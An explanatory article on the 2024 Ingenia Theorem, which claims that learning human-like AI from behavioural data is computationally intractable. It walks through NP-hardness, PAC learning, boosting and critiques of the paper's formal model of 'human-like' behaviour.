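# The 2024 proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is NP-hard

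## What does the 2024 paper claim, and what is needed to follow it?

The Ingenia Theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve problems. It concerns machine learning, which produces a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing it by hand. Six researchers published it in September 2024: Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest of Radboud University in the Netherlands, with Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. They interpret the theorem to mean that no efficient method can take samples of human behaviour and return a program that behaves like a human even slightly more often than chance.

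In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable, roughly, if every method for solving it takes impractically long once the problem gets large. They infer that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys", their word for systems that look like a human mind without approximating one. Their larger concern is cognitive science, where they want researchers to use AI to help build theories of the mind and to stop mistaking AI systems for minds. They accept computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation.

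*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2023) first appeared as a preprint on the psychology server PsyArXiv on 1 August 2023. By 23 August, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) was quoting its conclusion in his online notes. Van Rooij and colleagues revised the preprint in June 2024, when its page showed about 22,000 views and 6,200 downloads. After peer review, they published the paper online in *Computational Brain & Behavior* on 27 September 2024, and it appeared in the journal's December issue. The published abstract differs from the preprint's only in punctuation.

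The press release was blunter than the paper. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reproduces it under a headline that ends with the word "ever". In it, van Rooij calls the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can tackle any new problem as a person can) "impossible", and the pursuit of it "a fool's errand". Guest adds that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, because "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close". The trade publication Computable carried Guest's remark in Dutch. The paper uses a shorter time horizon, "the short-run", which it defines as the next few decades or so.

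### Three claims

The paper and its coverage contain three claims that are easy to run together.

1. The Ingenia Theorem: a formal problem called AI-by-Learning is intractable. In AI-by-Learning, a procedure receives samples of situations and behaviours, plus a size limit, and has to find a program that behaves appropriately more often than chance. This is a statement of mathematics.
2. Nobody can efficiently learn human-like AI from data about humans. This is a statement about engineers and people, and it follows from the theorem only if AI-by-Learning is a fair model of what the engineers are trying to do.
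3. AGI is not coming soon. This is a forecast, and it depends on how large the real problem is and on whether engineers have any other way of reaching the goal.

To get from the theorem to the claim about engineers, the authors imagine an idealised engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. If the problem is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, they argue, it can only be harder for real engineers with messy data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) contests this step, objecting that the proof concerns arbitrary data and not human behaviour.

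Van Rooij and colleagues make their forecast in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, they say that nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable, because that would require a tractable procedure for finding it, and the theorem rules one out. In the strong form, they say that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it. A reader could accept the weak form and still think AGI fairly likely.

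### Fast and slow methods

The rest of the argument depends on what complexity theorists mean by "intractable", which a toy learning problem can explain. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 1 or 0 to every string of four bits. For example, it might assign 1 if the first and last bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner is a procedure that is given some strings with their answers and has to find the rule.

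For simplicity, this example allows only rules of this form, which require some places in the string to hold a particular bit and ignore the rest. Each place has three options (must be 1, must be 0, free), so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules for four-bit strings, and a learner can try them all. For 100-bit strings there are 3¹⁰⁰ rules, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that tried a billion every second would need around 10³¹ years.

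A better method is for the learner to start with a list of every possible requirement, such as "first place must be 1" or "first place must be 0". For four bits, there are eight. Each time the learner receives a string with the answer 1, it crosses out the requirements that the string breaks. If 1011 has the answer 1, four requirements remain: first place 1, second place 0, third place 1 and fourth place 1. If 1101 also has the answer 1, the learner crosses out the requirements on the second and third places, which leaves the hidden rule. For strings of 100 bits, the list has 200 entries, so each sample takes at most 200 comparisons.

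The striking-out method runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than n^c, where n is the length of the input and c is some fixed number. Trying every rule takes exponential time, which means the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ or 3ⁿ. At n = 4, n² and 2ⁿ are both 16, but at n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues follow the field's convention of calling a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

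### NP, reductions and NP-hardness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example: are there 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other? Given a list of 300 names, a program only has to look up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Another standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each with at most three variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true.

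A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that an efficient solution to it would give efficient solutions to all of them. Computer scientists prove that a new problem Y is NP-hard by reduction. They take a problem X already known to be NP-hard and describe a quick way to translate every case of X into a case of Y. Anyone who could solve Y quickly could then solve X quickly too. The translation must go from X to Y, which is easy to get backwards.

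The toy rules are enough for a real reduction. Suppose a building has four rooms in a row, with a door between each neighbouring pair, and a guard in a room can watch all of that room's doors. The puzzle is whether two guards can watch every door. This puzzle, called vertex cover, is NP-hard for arbitrary floor plans and numbers of guards. To make it a learning problem, we represent each room by a position in a 4-bit string, and each door by a string with 0 at its two rooms and 1 elsewhere. The three door strings (0011, 1001 and 1100) get the answer 0, and one more string, 1111, gets the answer 1. The learning problem is whether any rule with at most two requirements fits these four samples.

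Since 1111 has the answer 1, the rule can only contain requirements of the form "this place must be 1". Each door string has the answer 0, so it must break at least one requirement. The rule therefore needs a requirement at one of that door's two rooms, which is where a guard would have to stand. The rule "second and third places must be 1" fits all four samples, and guards in rooms 2 and 3 watch all the doors. One requirement or one guard would be too few. The same translation works for any floor plan, so a method that always found short rules quickly would also place guards quickly.

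The striking-out method doesn't work here because it would return "all four places must be 1", which fits the samples but has four requirements when the limit is two. The limit on the size of the rule makes this version hard. AI-by-Learning also has a size limit, K, on the length of the learned program.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, but if any one of them has such an algorithm, then every problem in NP does too. Whether every problem in NP has one is the P versus NP question, which is still open as of December 2026. Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no, and the paper's use of "intractable" depends on an expectation of this kind.

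NP-hardness also doesn't determine how slow the best method must be. Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ steps for 3-SAT with n variables, and that a 1985 algorithm reduced the base from 2 to about 1.62, which is still exponential. Many researchers assumed that any algorithm for 3-SAT would take exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, though no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

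All these statements are about growth as n increases without limit, which can be far from the size of any real input. For example, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new algorithm only begins to beat exhaustive search at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Below that size the algorithm is exhaustive search, and no computer could store an input that large.

They are also statements about the worst case. An algorithm solves a problem only if it handles every input, so a problem can count as hard even if the hard inputs are rare. If the guard puzzle has 1,000 rooms in a single row, a guard in every second room is enough, and no search is needed. The puzzle is still NP-hard because other floor plans have no such shortcut. NP-hardness doesn't apply to a single floor plan, since a program could solve it by printing the correct answer for that plan.

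### Chance and promises

Learning from samples involves luck, so the proof has to deal with algorithms that use randomness. A randomised algorithm makes random choices as it runs and may sometimes give a wrong answer. BPP is the class of decision problems that such an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, by convention at most one in three on any input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer reduces this error. If each run is right two times in three, the majority answer of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in 3,000 times. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, the error can be pushed below the chance that the hardware itself fails.

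Suppose someone proposes one of the 4-bit rules and guarantees that it is right either on all strings or on exactly half of them. To find out which, we can draw 20 random strings with their correct answers and conclude "all" if the rule gets every one right. A rule that is right on half the strings passes this test with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The test needs 20 samples whether the strings have four bits or four thousand.

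The guarantee makes this a promise problem. In an ordinary decision problem, the algorithm must answer correctly on every input. In a promise problem, the input is guaranteed to belong to one of two groups. If an input belongs to neither, as with a rule that is right three quarters of the time, the algorithm may do anything.

Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem that van Rooij and colleagues reduce to AI-by-Learning, is also a promise problem. The input is a source of samples, each a string with a one-bit label, together with a size limit. The promise is that either some efficient program within the limit predicts the label perfectly, or no program within the limit does appreciably better than a coin flip. Although these cases are very different, the 20-sample test doesn't make them easy to tell apart. It works on one given rule, whereas Perfect-vs-Chance concerns all the programs within the limit,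 and their number grows exponentially with the limit.

Because methods may use randomness, "intractable" in the Ingenia Theorem means that no randomised polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning unless every problem in NP is in BPP.

### Learning in Valiant's sense

The usual mathematical model of learning from samples comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who introduced it in 1984. Its name is PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". It starts from a class of possible rules, such as the 81 rules on 4-bit strings. One of them, the target c, is the true rule. Strings x arrive at random from some distribution D, each with its correct answer c(x), and the learner has to return a rule h of its own. The learner succeeds if h is approximately correct, which means that

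Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ α for a fresh x drawn from D,

where α is the tolerated error, say 5%. Bad luck with the samples can ruin any learner, so it only has to succeed with probability at least 1 − β, where β might be 1%. That is the "probably". An efficient learner must do this in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β.

By these standards the striking-out method is a good learner. For strings of 100 bits, a standard calculation shows that about 2,300 samples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence, even though the class contains 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules. At 200 comparisons per sample, that is fewer than half a million comparisons. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. This holds well beyond the toy case, so a modest amount of data is usually enough, in principle, to single out a good short program, but the time it takes to find that program is a problem.

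PAC learning also imposes two worst-case requirements, as Hirahara and Nanashima describe in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*. The learner must cope with every target in the class and with every distribution of examples, so it cannot assume that the strings are evenly spread or typical. The same distribution supplies both the samples and the test, which makes the second requirement more reasonable. For example, suppose the target is "first and last bits both 1" and D only produces strings that begin with 0. The learner will never see the answer 1, but it can answer 0 every time and make no mistakes.

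Still, "every distribution" includes distributions built from a hard puzzle. Let D produce the four strings from the guard problem, 1111, 0011, 1001 and 1100, with probability one quarter each. A learner with an error below one quarter must get all four right, and if its rule can have only two requirements, finding that rule solves the guard problem. A PAC learner that kept to the size limit would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, even though nobody trying to learn a rule about strings would encounter those samples in those proportions.

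This trick works because the learner must answer with a restricted form of rule. If the learner may answer with any efficient program, the trick often fails, and Hirahara and Nanashima note that basing the hardness of learning on NP-hardness has been a key challenge for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a result that lies between those two settings. Hirahara's 2022 paper, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, using randomized reductions.

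## How does the paper turn learning human behaviour into a mathematical problem?

Hirahara's theorem is about programs and strings of bits, so van Rooij and colleagues first have to describe human behaviour in those terms before they can apply it to people. They do this with a thought experiment about Dr. Ingenia, an idealised engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can repeatedly sample what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. The method turns the samples into a program, which should respond to a new situation with something a person might do.

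Free access to a method doesn't make the method fast. Ingenia still has to run it, and drawing samples takes time too.

Informally, in the AI-by-Learning problem, Ingenia can sample from a distribution D, which captures how people behave in different situations, and has to find an algorithm that behaves approximately like D.

The authors grant computationalism, so they can assume that D comes from a computation, whether in one person's mind or in the minds of a finite group. At least one suitable algorithm therefore exists, the one that produced the data. Many others may work differently from human cognition and still behave much as people do. Ingenia only has to find any one of these algorithms.

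### Situations, behaviours and samples

Van Rooij and colleagues write each situation s as a string of n bits, where n is the length needed to hold all the relevant information. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, takes 24,000 bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible situations. The paper's example of a situation has 15 bits, which is enough for 32,768 possible situations.

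A behaviour b is a string of m bits, and B is the set of all 2^m such strings. The illustration uses nine bits, so there are 512 possible behaviours. In the proof, m is fixed while n can grow, so Ingenia's program always chooses from the same set of behaviours, however complicated the situation.

For each situation s, B_s is the set of behaviours on the menu that are appropriate, meaning that humans might behave this way in s. An appropriate behaviour needn't be polite or correct. If people often get a certain sum wrong, for example, the wrong answer belongs to B_s. B_s must never contain the whole menu, because then no program could go wrong in s.

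The data are a list of pairs, (s₁, b₁), (s₂, b₂) and so on, which Ingenia draws from the distribution D. D determines how often each situation comes up and how people respond to it. Each sample shows only one appropriate behaviour, so if B_s contains others, a program's answer can differ from the sample's and still be appropriate.

In the thought experiment, D is the human distribution, the actual distribution of human situation-behaviour pairs. The formal problem mentions only "a distribution" and a way of sampling from it. Restricting the distribution can make a large difference to learning. Under Valiant's definition, a PAC learner must cope with some distributions that no efficient program could sample from. A more lenient definition from 1993 requires success only on samplable distributions, those that an efficient program can sample from. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability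 makes learning easier*, constructed a class of rules that takes exponentially many samples to learn under Valiant's definition but only polynomially many under the lenient one.

### The program and its size

AI-by-Learning involves two algorithms. The learner takes samples and returns a program, which takes a situation and returns a behaviour. Ingenia can use any learner, but the program has to be in a particular language and can't be too long.

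The language can be any that the engineer thinks suitable for human-like AI, such as one that describes neural networks. Van Rooij and colleagues set a minimum so as to exclude languages that have no chance of capturing human cognition. The language must be able to express at least one of the following, or something equivalent:

- feedforward neural networks, in which numbers pass through layers of simple units in one direction
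- logic circuits, which combine bits with operations such as "and", "or" and "not"
- finite state machines, which read their input one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in.

The four-bit rules from the earlier toy example would be too weak, because they can only require certain positions to hold certain bits. None of them can express "exactly one of the first two bits is 1", but a small logic circuit can.

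The authors think a stronger requirement would be justified, namely that the language is Turing-complete (able to express any computation). In principle, people can think infinitely many different thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything computable. But the authors use only the weaker requirement.

The size limit K represents the computer memory Ingenia has for storing the program. Ingenia can buy more memory, but this creates a new instance of the problem with a larger K. According to van Rooij and colleagues, engineers who say that machine learning can produce AGI implicitly assume that their approach will keep working as K increases. The limit also helps make the problem hard, as it did in the guard puzzle.

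The authors also allow the restriction that every program in the language runs in polynomial time. A learner may need to run a program to find out whether it is any good. If some programs took exponential time, the learner could be slow merely because it was waiting for them to finish, not because learning is hard. With the restriction, any intractability has to come from the search for the program. In the guard puzzle, for example, checking whether the second and third places hold a 1 takes two comparisons, but finding such a short rule for a large building is hard.

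The paper's result holds whether or not the programs have to be fast. Van Rooij has long defended the "tractable cognition thesis", according to which human minds only carry out computations that are feasible in realistic time. If the thesis is right, the program Ingenia is looking for can itself be fast, but that does not make it easy to find.

### The formal statement

With these parts in place, AI-by-Learning reads as follows.

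**Given:** a whole number K, and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

**Task:** find a program of length at most K, in the chosen language, whose algorithm A satisfies

Pr_{s ∼ D_n} [A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The learner has to manage this with probability at least δ(n), where the probability is over the luck of the samples.

The left side of the formula is the chance that the program does something a human might do in a new situation. The notation s ∼ D_n means that situations of length n come up as often as they do in D, so common situations count for more than rare ones. On the right, |B_s| is the number of appropriate behaviours and |B| is the number of all behaviours. Their ratio is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate. The program has to beat this chance by a margin of ε(n).

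The notation has a small problem. The right side of the formula depends on s, which has no particular value there. The formula makes sense if every situation has the same number of appropriate behaviours, which seems to be what the authors mean when they write that this number is fixed.

The requirements on both the program and the learner are deliberately very weak. ε(n) and δ(n) only need to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large enough. At n = 100, a margin of 1/n is one percentage point, and 1/n² is a hundredth of a percentage point.

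### A small instance

Suppose a host offers a guest more soup. Two bits describe the situation. The first is 1 if the guest is hungry, and the second is 1 if it is raining. Two more bits describe the guest's behaviour, which has four possible values: 00 (say no), 01 (say yes), 10 (shake the head) and 11 (nod). Guests accept if they are hungry and decline if they aren't, in words or by gesture, whatever the weather.

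| Situation s | Meaning | Appropriate behaviours B_s |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | not hungry, dry | 00, 10 |
| 01 | not hungry, raining | 00, 10 |
| 10 | hungry, dry | 01, 11 |
| 11 | hungry, raining | 01, 11 |

Two of the four behaviours are appropriate in each situation, so chance level is 1/2. If all four situations are equally common and the margin ε is 1/4, a program has to behave appropriately at least three quarters of the time.

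The program "always answer 01" outputs yes in every situation. It is right only when the guest is hungry, so it scores 1/2 and fails. The program "write 0, then copy the first bit of the situation" is right every time. A third program, "write 0, then write 1 if both bits of the situation are 1, and 0 otherwise", is wrong only when the guest is hungry and the evening is dry, because it outputs no to soup. It scores exactly 3/4, so it passes.

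The learner receives only pairs like (10, 01), (01, 10) and (11, 11), without being told what the bits mean. Suppose it chooses between two programs, one that copies the first bit of the situation and one that copies the second, by comparing the last bit of each program's answer with the last bit of the sample. Situations 00 and 11 can't distinguish the programs because their two bits are equal. If the learner draws four samples, all of them come from these two situations with probability 1/16, and then it has to guess. It therefore returns the right program with probability 31/32. δ sets the minimum for this probability, whereas ε concerns how well the returned program performs.

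This instance is trivial. There are only 256 ways to assign a behaviour to each of the four situations, and 80 of them score at least 3/4, so a learner that ignored the data and picked one at random would succeed almost a third of the time. A learner could also store a table with an answer for every situation in eight bits. With 100-bit situations, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, which is more than any realistic K allows. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens as n grows, and they accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice when n is small.

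### Why the authors call this a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues list five ways in which Ingenia has it easier than a real engineer:

- (a) Ingenia can sample at random and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, errors or contamination.
- (c) Ingenia may produce the AI by any means, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) Ingenia only needs a slight chance of success, and success only means matching human behaviour slightly better than chance.
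- (e) An algorithm that meets this standard is guaranteed to exist.

Real engineers mostly train on text and images from the internet, and they often can't tell who produced a piece of data or what situation prompted it. Deciding where one behaviour stops and the next begins is also a problem, and the answer may depend on the engineer's theory of what people are doing.

A learner that could meet a high standard with messy data could also meet a low standard with clean data. So if no efficient learner can solve Ingenia's problem, none can solve the real one either. In complexity theory, a lower bound is a minimum on the resources that a problem requires. The authors regard the difficulty of Ingenia's problem as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data, and call it "a gross underestimation" of the real difficulty.

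This argument is sound as long as Ingenia's problem is easier in every respect that matters. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, who wrote *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the problem is harder in one respect, because the proof requires a learner that works for any distribution, not just the human one.

Idealisation (e) amounts to assuming that Ingenia has enough memory. Computationalism guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that it fits within K, and the formal statement doesn't guarantee this either. If K is too small, there is no suitable algorithm for Ingenia to find.

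### What the model flattens

The model's success criterion doesn't take into account how often people choose each appropriate behaviour, although the samples contain this information. Suppose that 95% of hungry guests say "yes" and 5% nod. A program that always nods fully meets the criterion, even though a group of real guests would mostly say "yes".

One could restore some of it by leaving rare behaviours out of B_s, such as those that fewer than one person in a hundred would show. One could also redefine a behaviour as a percentage, so that the program has to predict what share of guests will say "yes". Seven bits are enough for whole percentages, but the samples would then have to describe groups of people instead of single acts.

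Leaving out frequencies makes Ingenia's task easier, so the lower bound also applies to the harder task of reproducing them. A program that reproduced human frequencies accurately would nearly always behave appropriately too, so it would also solve AI-by-Learning. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* gives a similar result for a related task, learning from examples how to produce new work in the same style, such as music like Beethoven's rather than John Lennon's. If no polynomial-time algorithm can do PAC learning on samplable distributions, none can learn to create in this sense either.

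The encoding can partly account for interaction over time. In a conversation, the situation can be everything said so far, and the behaviour can be the next remark. Situations then become long, since an hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 430,000 bits. In the press release, van Rooij gives the example of someone who recalls a remark from a year ago, and n would have to be large enough for that too.

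Encoding the history doesn't capture how a program's own behaviour changes what happens next. In AI-by-Learning, the test situations always come from D, whatever the program did before. In a real conversation, one odd reply can lead to a situation that rarely arises between people and that the program may have learned nothing about. Errors also accumulate, so if each reply is appropriate 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-reply conversations will contain none. Modelling these effects would require the distribution of test situations to depend on the program. Learning theorists study models of this kind, including one in which a learner watches two parties exchange messages and then tries to impersonate one of them. The omission doesn't weaken the lower-bound argument either, since sustaining a whole conversation is harder than getting single replies right.

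Reinforcement learning is different because the paper's model may leave out something that would help. In this method, a program tries a behaviour, receives a score and adjusts. Idealisation (c) lets Ingenia use it, and Ingenia can score a program by comparing its answers with the samples. But the problem provides no other source of scores, so Ingenia can't make up a new situation, try a behaviour in it and ask a person whether it was appropriate.

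One could encode human ratings as samples, with a question and an attempted answer as the situation and "good" or "bad" as the behaviour. But the learner still couldn't choose which attempts people rate, and choosing can help it learn. For example, the earlier rule on four-bit strings assigns 1 if the first and last bits are both 1. A learner that knew the form of the rule, and knew that 1111 gets a 1, could identify the rule with four questions by flipping one bit at a time. With random samples, it would have to wait for informative strings to appear.

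How much this matters depends on the instance. If there are only two behaviours and one is appropriate, scoring an attempt in a sampled situation adds no information, because the sample already includes the appropriate behaviour. The gain comes from letting the learner pick the situation. Modelling that would require changing the "given" part of AI-by-Learning, and the new problem would need its own proof of hardness. Rewards for results, such as points for winning at chess, fit the model even less well, because they push a program towards winning whether or not a human would play that way.

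## What counts as "human-like" in the theorem?

In the formal version of AI-by-Learning, a program A is human-like enough if

Pr_{s ∼ D_n} [A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

and the learner has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Van Rooij and colleagues call this "an extremely low bar".

### How low the bar is

Suppose a program chooses among eight behaviours (m = 3 bits), and exactly one of them is appropriate in each situation. The chance level is then 12.5%. If situations have n = 1,000 bits and the margin ε(n) is 1/n², the program has to beat chance by one in a million. Over a million situations, random picking yields 125,000 appropriate behaviours on average, and the program needs an average of 125,001, so it can behave inappropriately in the other 874,999.

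If δ(n) is also 1/n², the learner may return a useless program in all but one of every million attempts. If Ingenia ran it five million times, the chance of at least one success would be above 99%.

The theorem allows any non-negligible ε(n) and δ(n). Even 1/n¹⁰ qualifies, although at n = 1,000 it is only 10⁻³⁰. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ does not qualify, because it eventually falls below 1/n^d for every constant d. The theorem requires a non-negligible advantage because a polynomial number of tests can detect one. To confirm an advantage of one in a million in the example, Ingenia would have to try the program in about a trillion new situations. A trillion is n⁴, so this counts as feasible. Confirming an advantage of 1/2ⁿ would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ tests.

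### A program that ignores the situation

The bar is even lower than these numbers, though this is a deduction from the formula, not a finding of van Rooij and colleagues.

Suppose that one of the eight behaviours, 011, is the appropriate one in 20% of situations. A program that always answers 011 ignores the situation, but it scores 20%, which is 7.5 percentage points above chance, so it passes. A learner can find such a program by drawing samples and counting which behaviour is most common. Even without samples, a learner that picks one of the eight constant answers at random will pick 011 one time in eight, which is far more often than a δ(n) of one in a million requires.

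For almost any distribution of situations, some program that always gives the same behaviour beats chance. Suppose there are eight behaviours and exactly one is appropriate in each situation. The shares of situations in which each behaviour is appropriate then add up to 100%, so they average 12.5%, which is also the chance level. Unless all eight shares are equal, at least one is above 12.5%, and the program that always gives that behaviour beats chance. The same argument works if several behaviours are appropriate in each situation, as long as the number is the same in every situation.

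A learner can therefore immediately handle any distribution that is lopsided by at least ε(n), so only distributions more balanced than that can be hard. In the example with n = 1,000, a distribution can be hard only if every behaviour is appropriate in between 12.4993% and 12.5001% of situations.

Even that isn't enough to make a distribution hard. A learner can test all 64,000 programs of the form "if bit 17 is 1, answer 011, otherwise answer 110" in polynomial time. For the distribution to be hard, none of these programs can beat chance by the margin, and neither can any program that uses two or three bits. The data have to look random under every quick check of this kind, as properly encrypted messages do.

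The choice of code can also create an imbalance. Five behaviours need three bits, which leaves three of the eight strings without a meaning. If one behaviour is appropriate in each situation, the most often appropriate one is right at least 20% of the time, while the chance level is still 12.5%.

Human behaviour is unlikely to be balanced this finely. In the soup example, where the pass mark was 75%, the program that always says yes scored only 50% because half the guests were hungry. If four in five are hungry, it scores 80% and passes. Or suppose the behaviour is choosing the next word in an English text from a list of 65,536 words (16 bits). Roughly 5% of words in English text are "the", so a program that always writes "the" is appropriate at least that often, and also in the many places where the writer could have used "the" but didn't. It would fail only if well over 3,000 different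 words were appropriate in every place.

### Do existing AI systems fail this standard?

Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AI systems produced in practice "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". This can't be true of the formal standard if the human distribution is lopsided, because a program that repeats one behaviour would then meet it, and so could a chatbot.

The paper points to the many errors that AI systems make, but a program can be wrong 87% of the time and still meet the theorem's standard. The paper also predicts that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". There are about 10³⁰¹ situations of 1,000 bits. If all are equally common, a program that is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong in about 10²⁹⁸ of them. A program can therefore make exponentially many errors and still behave in a way that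 hardly anyone could fault. Experiments that compare AI systems with people are better evidence, but they test against a different standard.

The best reply is to set a stricter standard, such as requiring the program to be right 99% of the time or to beat the best constant answer by ε(n). Baselines that ignore the input are familiar in machine learning, and a thesis by van der Bijl has chapters on constructing the best one for yes-or-no classification. The theorem would still hold with either change. The best constant answer never scores below chance, so a learner that meets the stricter standard on every distribution also meets the original one. If no efficient learner can meet the original standard, none can meet the stricter one.

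If the bar is higher, a lopsided distribution can also be hard to learn. For example, people might say "yes" in 20% of situations and, in the other 80%, follow a rule that looks random to anyone who doesn't know it. Always answering "yes" would clear the original bar, but no efficient learner would get close to 99%. Human behaviour could in principle have an easy part and a hard part like this.

The reply doesn't support the claim about existing systems. Even with the higher standard, the theorem shows only that every efficient learner fails on some distribution, and the human distribution needn't be one of those. Researchers would have to measure whether a given system behaves appropriately 99% of the time. The reply also means giving up one of the paper's five idealisations, that Ingenia only needs to match human behaviour slightly better than chance. Much of the force of the paper's conclusion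 comes from the idea that even a slight likeness is infeasible.

### Weak and strong learning

The theorem can be true even though a constant answer easily meets the standard, because the theorem requires the learner to meet it on every distribution. That is much harder, and learning theorists worked out how much harder around 1990.

A learner is weak if it does only slightly better than guessing, and strong if it can reach any accuracy short of 100%. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) defines the weak learner's advantage as more than 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, which is the same kind of margin as ε(n). Kearns (1988), in a machine learning class project called *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, asked whether an efficient weak learner always implies an efficient strong one. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it does and gave a method,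 called boosting, for turning a weak learner into a strong one.

Boosting relies on the breadth of the weak learner's guarantee, which, as *Boosting Simple Learners* (2020) defines it, covers an arbitrary target rule and an arbitrary distribution. One can therefore change the mix of samples and run the learner again, and it has to do better than guessing on the new mix too. With two possible behaviours, one of them appropriate, Schapire's method goes like this:

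1. Run the weak learner on the original samples. Say it returns a program that is right 60% of the time.
2. Throw away a third of the samples that this program gets right. Out of every 100 samples, 40 that it gets right and 40 that it gets wrong remain, so on this mix the program is no better than a coin flip. Run the learner on the new mix. Its second program has to beat a coin flip there, so it must pick up something that the first one missed.
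3. Keep only the samples on which the two programs disagree, and run the learner on those to get a third program.
4. Combine the three programs by majority vote.

If each program is wrong at most 40% of the time on its own mix, the vote is wrong at most 35.2% of the time on the original one. The gain is small, but the whole procedure is itself a slightly better weak learner, so it can be repeated. After six levels the error is at most about 0.24%, and the final program combines 3⁶ = 729 simple ones.

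This treatment rules out constant answers. If "yes" is appropriate in 60% of situations, the first program can be "always yes". In the second mix, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so both constant answers score 50% and the learner has to find a real connection between situations and behaviours.

Clearing the low bar is therefore harder than it seems. A learner that could clear it on every distribution would be powerful enough to learn almost perfectly, at least where a perfect program exists. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) includes this condition in its definition of a strong learner. In the thought experiment, however, Ingenia only has to clear the bar on the human distribution. The bar really is extremely low there, but the theorem doesn't show that Ingenia can't clear it.

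### How the size limit changes this

Unlike the standard theory of boosting, AI-by-Learning limits the length of the learned program to K. If each of the 729 programs in the example has length K, their combination is at least 729 times the limit.

The problem gets much worse with smaller margins. Later boosting methods run the learner many times in sequence, each time giving more weight to the samples that earlier programs got wrong. According to *Isomorphic Functionalities between Ant Colony and Ensemble Learning* (2026), the number of rounds grows like (1/γ²) log(1/error), where γ is the weak learner's advantage over guessing. For an advantage of one in a million, that is trillions of rounds. This is still polynomial in n, so the learner counts as efficient, but no reasonable K would be large enough for the result.

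A weak learner that respects the size limit therefore doesn't automatically give a strong learner that does. Short programs that do slightly better than chance could have been easy to find even if nearly perfect ones were hard to find. The Ingenia Theorem rules this out for learners that must handle every distribution. To this extent, requiring only slightly better than chance is a real concession to Ingenia, and the theorem is stronger than one about nearly perfect programs of the same length.

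The concession's importance depends on how realistic the limit K is. Ingenia can buy more memory, and with enough of it the combined program would fit. But the proof needs the limit because it relies on Hirahara's result about programs of limited size. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gave the first NP-hardness results for learning a subclass of polynomial-size circuits when the learner may return any efficient program.

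### Other meanings of "human-like"

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), another version of the critique mentioned earlier, argues that anyone who wants to repair the proof must first define "human-like" precisely. Most people who use the word probably mean something stricter than behaviour that is slightly more appropriate than chance, and the alternative definitions also differ from each other.

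One alternative is to compare how often people and the program give each response. Suppose that 70% of hungry guests say "yes" to more soup and 30% nod, while the program always says "yes". The program passes the theorem's test, but it falls short of a perfect match on two measures used in Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026). The statistical difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of frequencies, here (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the human frequency and the program's. It is infinite here because people sometimes nod and the program never does.

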